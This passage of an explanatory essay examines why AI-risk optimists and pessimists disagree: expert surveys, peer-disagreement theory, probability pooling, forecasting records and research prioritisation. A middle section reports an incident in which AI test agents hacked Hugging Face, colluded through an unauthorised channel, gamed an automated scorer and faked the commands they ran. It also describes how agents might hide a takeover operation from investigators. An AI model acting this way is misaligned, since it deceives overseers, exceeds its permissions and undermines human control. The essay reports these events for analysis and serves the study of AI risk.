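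Tom can't use the rule to estimate how many serious problems remain unseen. Dai found it "crazy" that he could still come up with an argument this late that was as simple as the one about legibility, if it was correct, important and new. If it was, people have probably overlooked other arguments like it, though some of those could be good news. A commenter suspected that people had neglected many of the problems on any such list for good reason.

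### Field's survey of what experts know

There is little direct evidence on whether optimists know less. The best comes from Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people who had worked in machine learning or published on it, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading conference. Of the 111 who took part, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

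Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Another was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than people. Participants also rated four ideas from ordinary machine learning and said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field did not ask for a survival estimate, so the closest measure is how much participants agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated".

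People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with its premises.

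These results fit the first part of the claim only weakly. With a correlation of −0.23, familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of that 5% could come from the safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and were far more worried than anyone else. When asked whether the risks are overstated, on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27. Field's averages for the safety researchers all match multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. A rough calculation suggests that those seven people would produce more than half of the correlation if they also scored two points higher than everyone else for familiarity.

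Concern may also lead to familiarity, just as the machine learning researchers who had thought most about AI risk may have been worried to begin with. A student who worries about AI is more likely to pick up the vocabulary than one who finds the idea silly. Field asked about familiarity and concern in the same survey, so his correlations can't show which came first.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is roughly what the term describes. His abstract makes the gap in knowledge look larger by reporting that 21% had heard of the concept. In his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

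The four safety terms also come from a literature written largely by people worried about AI. Field didn't ask whether participants knew the main reasons for expecting AI to go well, so his survey can't show who knows more considerations overall. Safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, especially its harder ideas, which a sceptic could cite as evidence that pessimists are the ones missing something.

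### What happens when people hear an argument

Field also tested the second part of the claim, which is about how people would respond to learning more. He gave each participant one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, one by the technologist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. When participants rated the nine statements again, they were slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to rule out chance.

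Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each. A reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment can't show what a year of study would do. Field took the small changes as a sign that people hold coherent worldviews that one passage won't shift, and some of the written comments fit that interpretation. One participant who had just read a warning dismissed it as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

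AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a larger test, though AI Impacts calls it small and scrappy. About 570 people took part in four polls. They gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments (including a control), and said how compelling they found it. AI Impacts then checked whether their probabilities had changed.

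The argument from expert opinion was meant to show that AI is risky, but it lowered the average probability of catastrophe. Its text suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%, which was lower than many participants' own estimates. The same text would have been bad news for someone who had started at 0.1%. The effect of a fact depends on what a person already believed, so a pessimist can't assume that an alarming fact will also alarm an optimist. The small model leaves this out because it counts each consideration as good or bad for everybody.

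Experts who certainly know the arguments also disagree with each other. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI would play out and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think.

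### Shulman and Dai on a consideration both knew

Two well-informed people can disagree about one consideration, as Dai and Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, did in 2013 under the LessWrong post *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*. Shulman was arguing against a participant who thought that AI would probably bring doom, and that if it didn't, there was a good chance MIRI would deserve the credit.

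Shulman pointed out that people could use AI systems not far above human ability to make later systems safe. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 such AIs, running 1,200 times as fast as a person, should be able to do it in less than a month. The speed alone would reduce 50 years to half a month. People could keep these AIs under control in the meantime, because designers can test copies of an AI, read its internal states and alter its desires, none of which they can do with a human employee.

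Dai didn't dispute that AI could speed up technical work. But he thought that making a superintelligence safe depends on solving philosophical problems, such as those about consciousness and the foundations of decision-making, and that an AI could be a powerful problem-solver without being able to do philosophy. Shulman answered that the AI would only need to predict human philosophical judgements accurately. Dai replied that unless an AI was specially designed to do this, by the time it could, it would probably be far beyond humans in many other fields, and therefore dangerous.

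Shulman then suggested smaller tasks, such as writing a machine-checkable proof of a lemma or predicting which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful. Dai noticed that people would still be doing much of the philosophical work, so he couldn't see how the whole job would take only a month. He also feared that such AIs would speed up the development of more powerful AI more than they would safety research.

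Shulman agreed that his examples had been too narrow and that AI with the wrong mix of abilities would make things worse. But he thought there would still be many options, such as using the AIs' technical skills to build other AIs that are better at philosophy, or to write software that detects unintended behaviour. Dai objected that compressing 50 years of work into a month would leave people almost no time to check any of it. Shulman replied that he had offered the plan as a reason to doubt very high estimates of risk, and had never said it was free of risk. Dai said "then ok, that makes sense" as an answer to anyone who thinks that either MIRI's plan succeeds or the world dies.

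By the end, Dai and Shulman were arguing about how much faster safety research would go than other AI research, how long the leading project's head start would last, and how much governments would cooperate. Dai put most of his hope in one group gaining a large lead, while Shulman thought past technological races made a lead of more than a month quite plausible. Missing information played a small part. Shulman had set out his idea more fully in a talk at FHI that Dai hadn't seen, and Dai asked for a copy. But nobody could have inferred from one man's greater optimism alone that he knew less.

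Later writers have continued the argument without settling it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that AI will make researchers much more productive, both those who work on safety and those who work on making AI more capable, to the extent that anyone can tell the two apart. It also predicts that companies will deploy AI in high-stakes settings without waiting for a period when expert AI scientists could work on safety first. The first prediction supports Shulman's idea that AI can help, and both support Dai's worry that the help may come too late or go to the wrong people.

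### Why lists of dangers grow long

Pessimists may be missing considerations too. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that people put more effort into finding reasons to worry about AI than into finding reasons not to. The career choices that skew surveys of safety researchers probably also skew what gets written, because someone who finds the arguments for danger weak usually goes back to other work and publishes nothing on the subject. If so, a person who reads everything available will learn most of the reasons to worry but miss many of the reasons not to.

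Suppose that in the world with six bad considerations and four good ones, Maya has found all the bad ones but only two of the good ones. She knows eight of the ten and estimates a 30% chance of survival, when the right answer is 49%. Someone who knows only three bad ones and two good ones estimates 66%, which is slightly closer. A well-read person who has seen a skewed selection of the arguments can therefore be further off than someone who knows fewer of them.

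Outside the community that studies existential risk, the imbalance may be reversed. AI companies have far more money than their critics and a commercial interest in reassuring arguments. If people search ten times as hard for dangers as for safeguards, a reader should be less impressed by the number of dangers they find, but the unequal effort doesn't weaken any particular argument.

A commenter on *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* recalled that MIRI's researchers deliberately tried to think of everything that could go wrong, and thought this was the right way to work with the whole human future at stake. The commenter argued that anyone who does this well will list more problems than occur, so readers will be surprised when things go better than they expected from the list. In the commenter's view, MIRI had missed one or two problems, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to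 ignore its safety training), but had otherwise foreseen almost everything that had happened, "plus quite a bit more".

Listing possible dangers helps people design a safe system, but it is a poor way to collect evidence for a probability. Someone who lowers their odds of survival for every danger on the list will end up too pessimistic unless people have searched equally hard for safeguards. But not every danger that has failed to appear so far is evidence for the optimists, since MIRI's worst fears were about systems much more capable than today's.

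The post itself describes a hopeful consideration that pessimists may have underrated. Its author believes MIRI's researchers doubted that AI could transform the economy without also having dangerous abilities. Language models have since become very useful, although they couldn't seize power if they tried. So the first AI to transform the economy may be "really dumb" in many ways, and people could use it for safety research, much as Shulman had hoped. A commenter objected that most of the risk comes from superintelligence a few years later. The author agreed, and took the usefulness of such limited models as a reason to think automated safety research is viable, not that alignment will solve itself.

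Pessimists miss such considerations partly because optimists often argue for them badly. The post's author complains that casual optimists point to how nice Anthropic's language model Claude is. Claude's niceness doesn't answer Hubinger's worry about training AI to pursue long-term goals. A pessimist who hears only the argument about niceness may reasonably conclude that optimists have nothing better.

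### How to tell ignorance from disagreement

Two people can check whether either has missed the other's best argument by each explaining it until the other accepts the explanation. If Tom can explain why Maya expects nobody to correct a misaligned AI, and he still puts the chance of that failure at 0.2, he hasn't missed her argument. Most participants in the adversarial collaboration could explain the other side's main arguments this way, and their estimates hardly changed. But this test covers only the arguments that someone thinks to mention.

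Soares suggests a way to find other missed considerations. In his dialogue with the researcher who thinks he is overconfident, he proposes that they each list methods of training AI with the known dangers in mind, then swap lists. The researcher could check whether Soares had overlooked a useful method. Soares could explain why he expects each method to fail, or find one that surprised him and change his mind. The same exchange can work for survival estimates if both people list considerations that raise and lower the odds of survival, and write down how much each one changes their estimate before seeing the other's list.

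Suppose Tom finds two new dangers on Maya's list and thinks each should multiply his odds of survival by 0.6. His estimate falls from 97% to 92%. Maya finds three new safeguards on his list, each of which multiplies her odds by 1.5, and her estimate rises from 57% to 82%. The considerations they had missed would then explain 30 of the 40 percentage points between their original estimates. If neither had found anything new, they would know that they disagree about how much the considerations matter, as Shulman and Dai did. They should remove duplicates before comparing lists, or the person with the longer list will seem to know more than he or she does.

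People can also check their survival estimates by keeping a dated record of them and of what changed them. Someone who has lowered their estimate by a few points after each of the last six things they read, and expects the next to do the same, should lower it now. If people who were already worried chose all six, the reader should next read the best case for optimism they can find.

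## How far to move towards people who disagree

Suppose Tom puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and Maya puts it at 50%. Each can explain the other's arguments, but neither has changed their estimate. Tom hasn't yet treated the disagreement itself as evidence, even though Maya seems as able and well informed as he is. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued for decades about how much such a disagreement should change a person's estimate.

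### When two people can't agree to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule, and their estimates of a probability are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people saw different evidence and never described it to each other.

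People can reach agreement just by telling each other their probabilities. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random and asks how likely it is to be 3 or 4. Maya learns only whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Tom learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. Each knows what kind of hint the other got. The number is 1, so Maya says 1/3 and Tom says 1/2. Maya then repeats 1/3. If her hint had been 4–6, she could have worked out from Tom's answer that the number was 4, and she would have changed her answer to 1. Because she kept it at 1/3, Tom can rule out 4, and he moves to 1/3 too.

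The proof also relies on assumptions that summaries leave out. Lederman (2015) identifies four in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. It must be common knowledge what the shared prior is, that both people update on it correctly, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that both update only on things that are true. If any one of these assumptions is weakened in a natural way, people with the same prior can disagree.

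Disputes about AI don't meet most of these conditions. Garfinkel had the impression that some people start near 50% and others much lower, so they don't share a prior. Few pessimists are sure that optimists reason without wishful thinking, and optimists have similar doubts about people who built careers on the danger. Both sides also rely on news reports that later turn out to be wrong. So the adversarial collaboration could end with one group at 20% and the other at 0.12% without anyone being irrational. Still, Aumann's result makes it harder for Tom to ignore Maya's estimate, because he has to say which condition fails. If he says she started from a higher prior, he also needs a reason to prefer his own.

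### Meeting in the middle

Philosophers discuss the same problem as disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging a question. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally reliable at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has a reason to trust their own answer more, so both should become much less confident. Adam Elga defends a general rule, the equal weight view. Under this rule, you estimate before working out an answer how likely you are to be the one who is right if the two of you disagree, which is 50% for peers, and you keep to that estimate when you do disagree.

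Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view throws away the original evidence. Suppose the arguments about AI support 3%, and Tom has read them correctly while Maya has made a mistake. If both move to the middle, Tom gives up a reasonable estimate only because of Maya's mistake. Kelly thinks Maya's opinion counts for something, but so do the arguments themselves, and whoever weighed them correctly may move less. However, Maya also believes that she weighed them correctly, and a misreading feels the same as a correct reading. Kelly may be right about what Tom ought to believe, but Tom can't easily use the advice. The equal weight view also has trouble with disagreement about itself, since many able philosophers reject it and anyone who accepts it therefore seems bound to become unsure of it.

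Elga also allows an exception that could cover most disputes about AI. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about related questions too, and each takes the other's answers to those as a sign of poor judgement, so neither regards the other as a peer. Tom and Maya probably disagree in this way about how companies behave, how far today's models resemble future ones, and how much to trust long arguments. But both of them can use this exception, and at most one of them can be right to do so. Tom would do better to ask how much he'd have trusted Maya on an unfamiliar technical question unrelated to AI. If he'd have trusted her about as much as himself, staying at exactly 3% is hard to defend.

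### Counting one opinion several times

Before Tom moves his estimate towards Maya's, he needs to know whether hers is an independent impression or an all-things-considered belief. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments alone, before giving weight to what others believe. Shah's 90% was an independent impression. An all-things-considered belief is what a person believes after adjusting towards others. It is better to act on than an independent impression, but worse to report in a survey.

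Suppose that, from the arguments alone, Ana would put the risk at 40% and each of her four colleagues would put it at 10%. The colleagues respect Ana and move halfway towards her, to 25%. The average in a survey of the five is now 28%, although their independent impressions average 16%. Ana's impression accounts for all of her own answer and half of each colleague's, so it has three-fifths of the weight in the average instead of one-fifth. If all five then read the survey and move halfway to its average, their answers fall between 26.5% and 34%. An outsider might think that five people had independently reached similar conclusions.

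The same thing happens if the respected colleague is an optimist. People can reduce this double counting by publishing both numbers, or at least saying which one they are giving. Some would remain, because even independent impressions overlap when people have read the same essays.

### Pooling 3% and 50%

If Tom's and Maya's figures are both independent impressions and Tom weights them equally, he still has to choose how to combine them. The plain average is 26.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Tom's odds are 3 to 97, or 0.031, and Maya's are 1 to 1, or 1. The square root of their product is 0.176, equivalent to a probability of 15%.

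| | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 50% | 26.5% | 15% |
| One in a million and 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 3% and 50%, pooled, and then evidence multiplies the odds by 5 | 64% | 47% |
| The same evidence first, and then pooled | 48% | 47% |

The geometric mean gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after learning something they both interpret the same way, as the last two rows show. It has also scored better than the plain average in two large comparisons of forecasts, though that evidence isn't conclusive and none of the forecasts were about extinction.

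The plain average is exactly right for someone who thinks that one of the two estimates is correct and has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for it with the example of a person who must rely on two experts, one at 1% and the other at 10%. Its defenders can also explain why it matters in the table whether the estimates are pooled before or after updating on the evidence. Evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 5 was about 2.7 times as likely on Maya's estimate as on Tom's. Pooling first in effect gives Maya more credit for that, so her weight rises from 50% to 73%, and the result is 64%. The geometric mean leaves both weights unchanged.

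Each method handles extreme answers badly. The plain average is almost the same whether Tom says 3% or one in a million, though the second is a far stronger claim. The geometric mean falls to zero if one person answers zero, as many survey respondents do. Its result can also depend on how a survey divides the outcomes. Suppose Tom splits his 3% into 1% for extinction and 2% for disempowerment, and Maya splits her 50% into 40% and 10%. Pooling the three outcomes separately and adding the two bad ones gives 13.4% instead of 15%.

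The geometric mean suits people who understand a question in the same way but have different evidence about it. Much of the dispute about AI seems to be over which picture of the world is right, which favours the plain average more than usual. Tom may also have reasons to trust himself more than Maya. If he gives his own view twice the weight of hers, his estimate still at least triples, to 19% by the plain average or 9% by the geometric mean.

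### What track records can settle

Equal weights are only a default, and a record of past accuracy would be a good reason to change them. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a partial check, because 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple forecast of no change.

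Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three language model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
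| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was still expecting too little progress.

Experts gave higher risk estimates than superforecasters in 2022 and came closer on AI, so a pessimist might trust them more about survival. But experts were further off on green technology, where they expected too much progress. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. One explanation for both results is that experts expect more change in general. The four AI results also probably amount to fewer than four independent tests, because unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them.

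The institute then compared individuals and found that those who had been more accurate didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so this record gives Tom no reason to move towards either side.

Accuracy about capabilities would be weak evidence about survival even if the correlation had been stronger. A forecaster can correctly predict when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be wrong about whether companies will notice that a system is misaligned. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. Raising that to 100%, with nothing else changed, would have moved their 0.12% estimate to only 0.13%. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it doesn't show what powerful AI will do once it arrives.

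### The complaint about early predictions

Pessimists could build a more relevant record by predicting how AI systems will behave before they become dangerous. Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares don't do this. They say that a theory of how AI training goes wrong should have testable consequences for today's systems, because otherwise nobody could show it to be false. A pessimist can always say that a well-behaved model is too weak to misbehave, or is pretending.

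One reply is that a theory about what happens above some level of ability may be true even if it implies little about systems below that level. This is correct, but it also means that no test has yet given us reason to trust the theory. A better reply is that pessimists have made early predictions. One, on Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material, was that instrumental convergence would appear once a goal-directed AI understood that it was an AI, running on a computer and surrounded by programmers. Language models could soon recite all of these facts, and for years they showed little sign of trying to gain power, so critics counted the prediction as a failure.

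*AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander helped write in 2025, offered an explanation. Early chatbots mostly imitated people and had few goals of their own, but companies were starting to train agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks, by rewarding success. *AI 2027* predicted that this training would produce goals built around succeeding, and that old-fashioned misalignment would return with them. The prediction could have been wrong, because capable agents might have turned out to respect their limits.

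Optimists face a similar complaint. If they predict that people will fix problems as they appear, any failure short of catastrophe is consistent with their prediction. They need to say which failure, or which unfixed problem, would change their minds.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to stay isolated from one another. The model that drove the attack was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. OpenAI had also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do.

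METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, independently investigated the behavior of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) reports that their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked on every task, then spent days looking for ways to make the automated scorer accept it.

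Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of those 700 were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own task to help the others. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. Early accounts, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, had said that the agents were after the test answers, so anyone who changed their views in July because of that motive relied on a false claim.

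Alexander thought the attack confirmed what pessimists had been saying. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, he calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its creators didn't intend. Toner (2026), who runs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, agreed in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that it was no surprise. Zvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, quotes a reader's advice to take seriously that "the people who predicted all this will continue to be right". Gary Marcus has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, but *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* shows that he was worried too, so a low opinion of AI's abilities can go with concern about its risks.

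Others blamed OpenAI rather than its agents. According to the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told a programme that basic engineering would have prevented the attack. Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'* quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun, who thought OpenAI was advertising how powerful its technology is. He added that defenders can use the same abilities to make systems safer. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that official inquiries that focus on the agents' behaviour could give the company a defence.

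These critics aren't necessarily optimists, and their point can support either side. If ordinary care would have stopped the agents, the problem is easier to fix than pessimists fear. But Maya has a reason to keep her high estimate of the chance that nobody corrects the failure if a leading company didn't take that care. The advertising theory is the weakest of these readings. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI said its own models were responsible, and OpenAI paused some training afterwards.

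The economist Tyler Cowen seems to have found the modest damage mildly reassuring. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander compares this to a patient who learns he has early-stage cancer and relaxes because his first symptom is only a cough. The comparison works if we already know that the danger will grow. Agents will probably become more capable, but optimists and pessimists disagree about whether the agents' behaviour will get better or worse as companies respond.

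Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned pessimists against claiming too much. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training, in which case the attack can't be evidence that such training fails, though he wasn't sure the training would have helped. The test may have encouraged cheating, because its instructions required agents to use the intended method but didn't always make clear what that was.

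Neither side predicted the attack in much detail. *AI 2027* deserves some credit for describing the general pattern in advance, but Alexander points to an argument, not a dated probability. Cotra has worried about AI takeover for years, and she lists five things she had wrong when she began investigating, including the number of agents, the amount of communication and the attempts to falsify records. In Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an economist admits to first assuming that a state such as China or Russia was responsible. The attack also fits the expectation of optimists like Shah that weaker systems would fail first.

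Since both stories fit the attack, it should move estimates only moderately. Suppose Tom and Maya agree that such an event was 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Tom's 3% becomes 4.4% and Maya's 50% becomes 60%. If they think it was three times as likely, they end at 8.5% and 75%. The gap between them grows in percentage points, although they interpret the evidence the same way.

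Cotra herself moved a long way. She felt the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Commenters asked how agents could seize power so soon, but she expects a slower process, in which agents first set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company and then draw more capable models into it. She also fears that this was the last clear warning, because agents that tried to fool human investigators could hide their tracks better. If she is right, optimists have much less reason to hope that people will learn from early failures.

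Part of this is a checkable prediction. In August 2026 Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. This prediction resembles the adversarial collaboration's question about AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown. Before the six months are up, Tom and Maya could write down how each result would change their estimates.

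## From an estimate to a research priority

Maya and Tom may still put the risk at 50% and 3% after comparing their arguments, and both have to decide what to work on or fund. Their estimates help less with that decision than people often assume. Two people with the same survival estimate can reasonably choose opposite projects, and an optimist and a pessimist can reasonably choose the same one.

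### What a small project is worth

Suppose a project improves humanity's odds of survival by the same small factor, however dangerous AI turns out to be. In log-odds, that means adding a fixed amount, δ. If p is the chance of survival, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), and the project raises p by roughly

p(1−p) × δ.

If p is the estimated probability of survival, the product p(1−p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 5% or 95%. The product is small near 95% because little risk is left to remove, and near 5% because a small improvement in the odds rarely changes the outcome.

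| Survival estimate | p(1−p) | Points gained if the odds rise by 10% | Points gained if the odds rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.5 | 29.5 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1.6 | 51.4 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.4 | 40.9 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.5 | 17.6 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

By this formula, a pessimist at 20% and an optimist at 80% should value a small project about equally. Maya should value it nearly nine times as highly as Tom, because p(1−p) is 0.25 for her and 0.029 for him.

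The formula fails when a project's effect depends on how dangerous AI is. Some work removes a share of the risk. Shah, for example, guessed that longtermists might halve it. Halving a 3% risk adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of survival, and halving a 95% risk adds 47.5, so such work becomes more valuable as the estimated risk rises. The formula also fails for big changes. Raising the odds of survival tenfold adds over six times as many percentage points when the chance of survival is 5% as when it is 95%, which may help explain why pessimists are drawn to drastic measures such as a worldwide halt to AI development.

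A project can also achieve almost nothing even when the overall estimate makes it look valuable. Suppose Maya's estimate is 50% because she thinks AI is equally likely to be nearly harmless, with a 99.9% chance of survival, or nearly hopeless, with a 0.1% chance. In either case p(1−p) is about 0.001, so the project is worth about 1/250 of what it would be worth if p were 50%.

### Easy, medium and hard worlds

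A person choosing between projects therefore needs to know how their estimate breaks down. One way to break it down is to consider separately the worlds where making AI safe is easy, medium or hard. Suppose that, without further work, humanity has a 95% chance of survival in easy worlds, 50% in medium worlds and 5% in hard worlds. Research agenda A would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points in medium worlds and leave it unchanged in the others. Agenda B would raise it by 1 point in medium worlds and 5 in hard worlds.

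| Person | Easy | Medium | Hard | Survival estimate | Value of A (points) | Value of B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 35% | 5% | 75% | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Pessimist | 5% | 25% | 70% | 21% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Undecided, expects a medium world | 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Undecided, expects an extreme | 45% | 10% | 45% | 50% | 1 | 2.35 |

The optimist should choose A and the pessimist B. The last two people should also choose differently, even though both put survival at 50%.

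To find where the choice switches, let m be the weight a person gives to medium worlds and h the weight they give to hard ones. A is worth 10m and B is worth m + 5h, so A is better when

10m > m + 5h, or m > (5/9)h.

The probability of easy worlds doesn't affect the choice of agenda, because neither agenda helps there. An optimist who gives 80% to easy worlds, 5% to medium and 15% to hard estimates a 79% chance of survival, but she should still choose B, the pessimist's agenda, because most of the danger she expects is in hard worlds.

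The result depends on guesses about what each agenda achieves and on its side effects. If B added only 2.5 points in hard worlds, its value to the pessimist would fall to 2 and she should switch to A. Suppose instead that A requires training more powerful models, which speeds up everyone's AI development and lowers the chance of survival in hard worlds by 4 points. The optimist would still value A at 3.3 points, but the pessimist would value it at −0.3 and think that A's supporters were making things worse. Some of the anger between safety researchers at AI companies and their critics probably comes from a difference like this one.

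### Four real agendas

Real research agendas don't fit these categories exactly, but most of them help more in some worlds than in others.

| Agenda | Where it probably helps most | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on current models | Medium worlds | More capable systems may behave differently |
| Theoretical alignment research | Hard worlds | Researchers may finish too late, or developers may ignore them |
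| Governance, such as audits and safety rules | Medium worlds, and hard ones if it leads to a halt | Governments may not act, and companies may evade the rules |
| A halt to development | Hard worlds | Countries may refuse or cheat |

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses a similar division, into three scenarios, to explain the company's research. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse and shifts in power. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control an AI much more capable than themselves, so they should not build one.

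Anthropic's plans depended on how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In an optimistic scenario, it might turn to helping policymakers with problems such as shifts in power. In an intermediate scenario, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and share those methods with others. Easier intermediate scenarios might only require improving its existing methods, while harder ones might require mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. In a pessimistic scenario, it would collect evidence that safety methods can't work and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent dangerous AI.

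It called this a portfolio approach and gave no probabilities, but it expected safety research to make the most difference in intermediate worlds. Someone who gave each kind of world in the example a one-third probability would value A at 3.3 points and B at 2, and would also put most of their effort into intermediate worlds.

Anthropic also wanted to find out which scenario it was in. In the example, if the pessimist could learn this before choosing, she would pick A in medium worlds and B in hard ones, and gain an average of 6 points instead of 3.75. With the same knowledge, the optimist would gain 3.75 instead of 3.5. So research that measures how hard the problem is would be worth nine times as much to the pessimist. But it would be least reliable in the worlds she fears. Anthropic warned that a very pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until someone built very powerful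 AI.

### What Anthropic thinks now

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's current position in two essays in the autumn of 2026. Like the 2023 statement, they give no survival estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk of disaster depends on how people train, test and govern AI systems, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that good choices can make it very small. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

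Of the 2023 scenarios, Amodei still seems to give most weight to those in which hard work can succeed, but he now wants companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

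He also gave two reasons to worry more. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown a level of misalignment that could be catastrophic in a more capable group. But the argument about time would hold even if his overall estimate had stayed the same, because it rests on a change in how much a year of delay could achieve.

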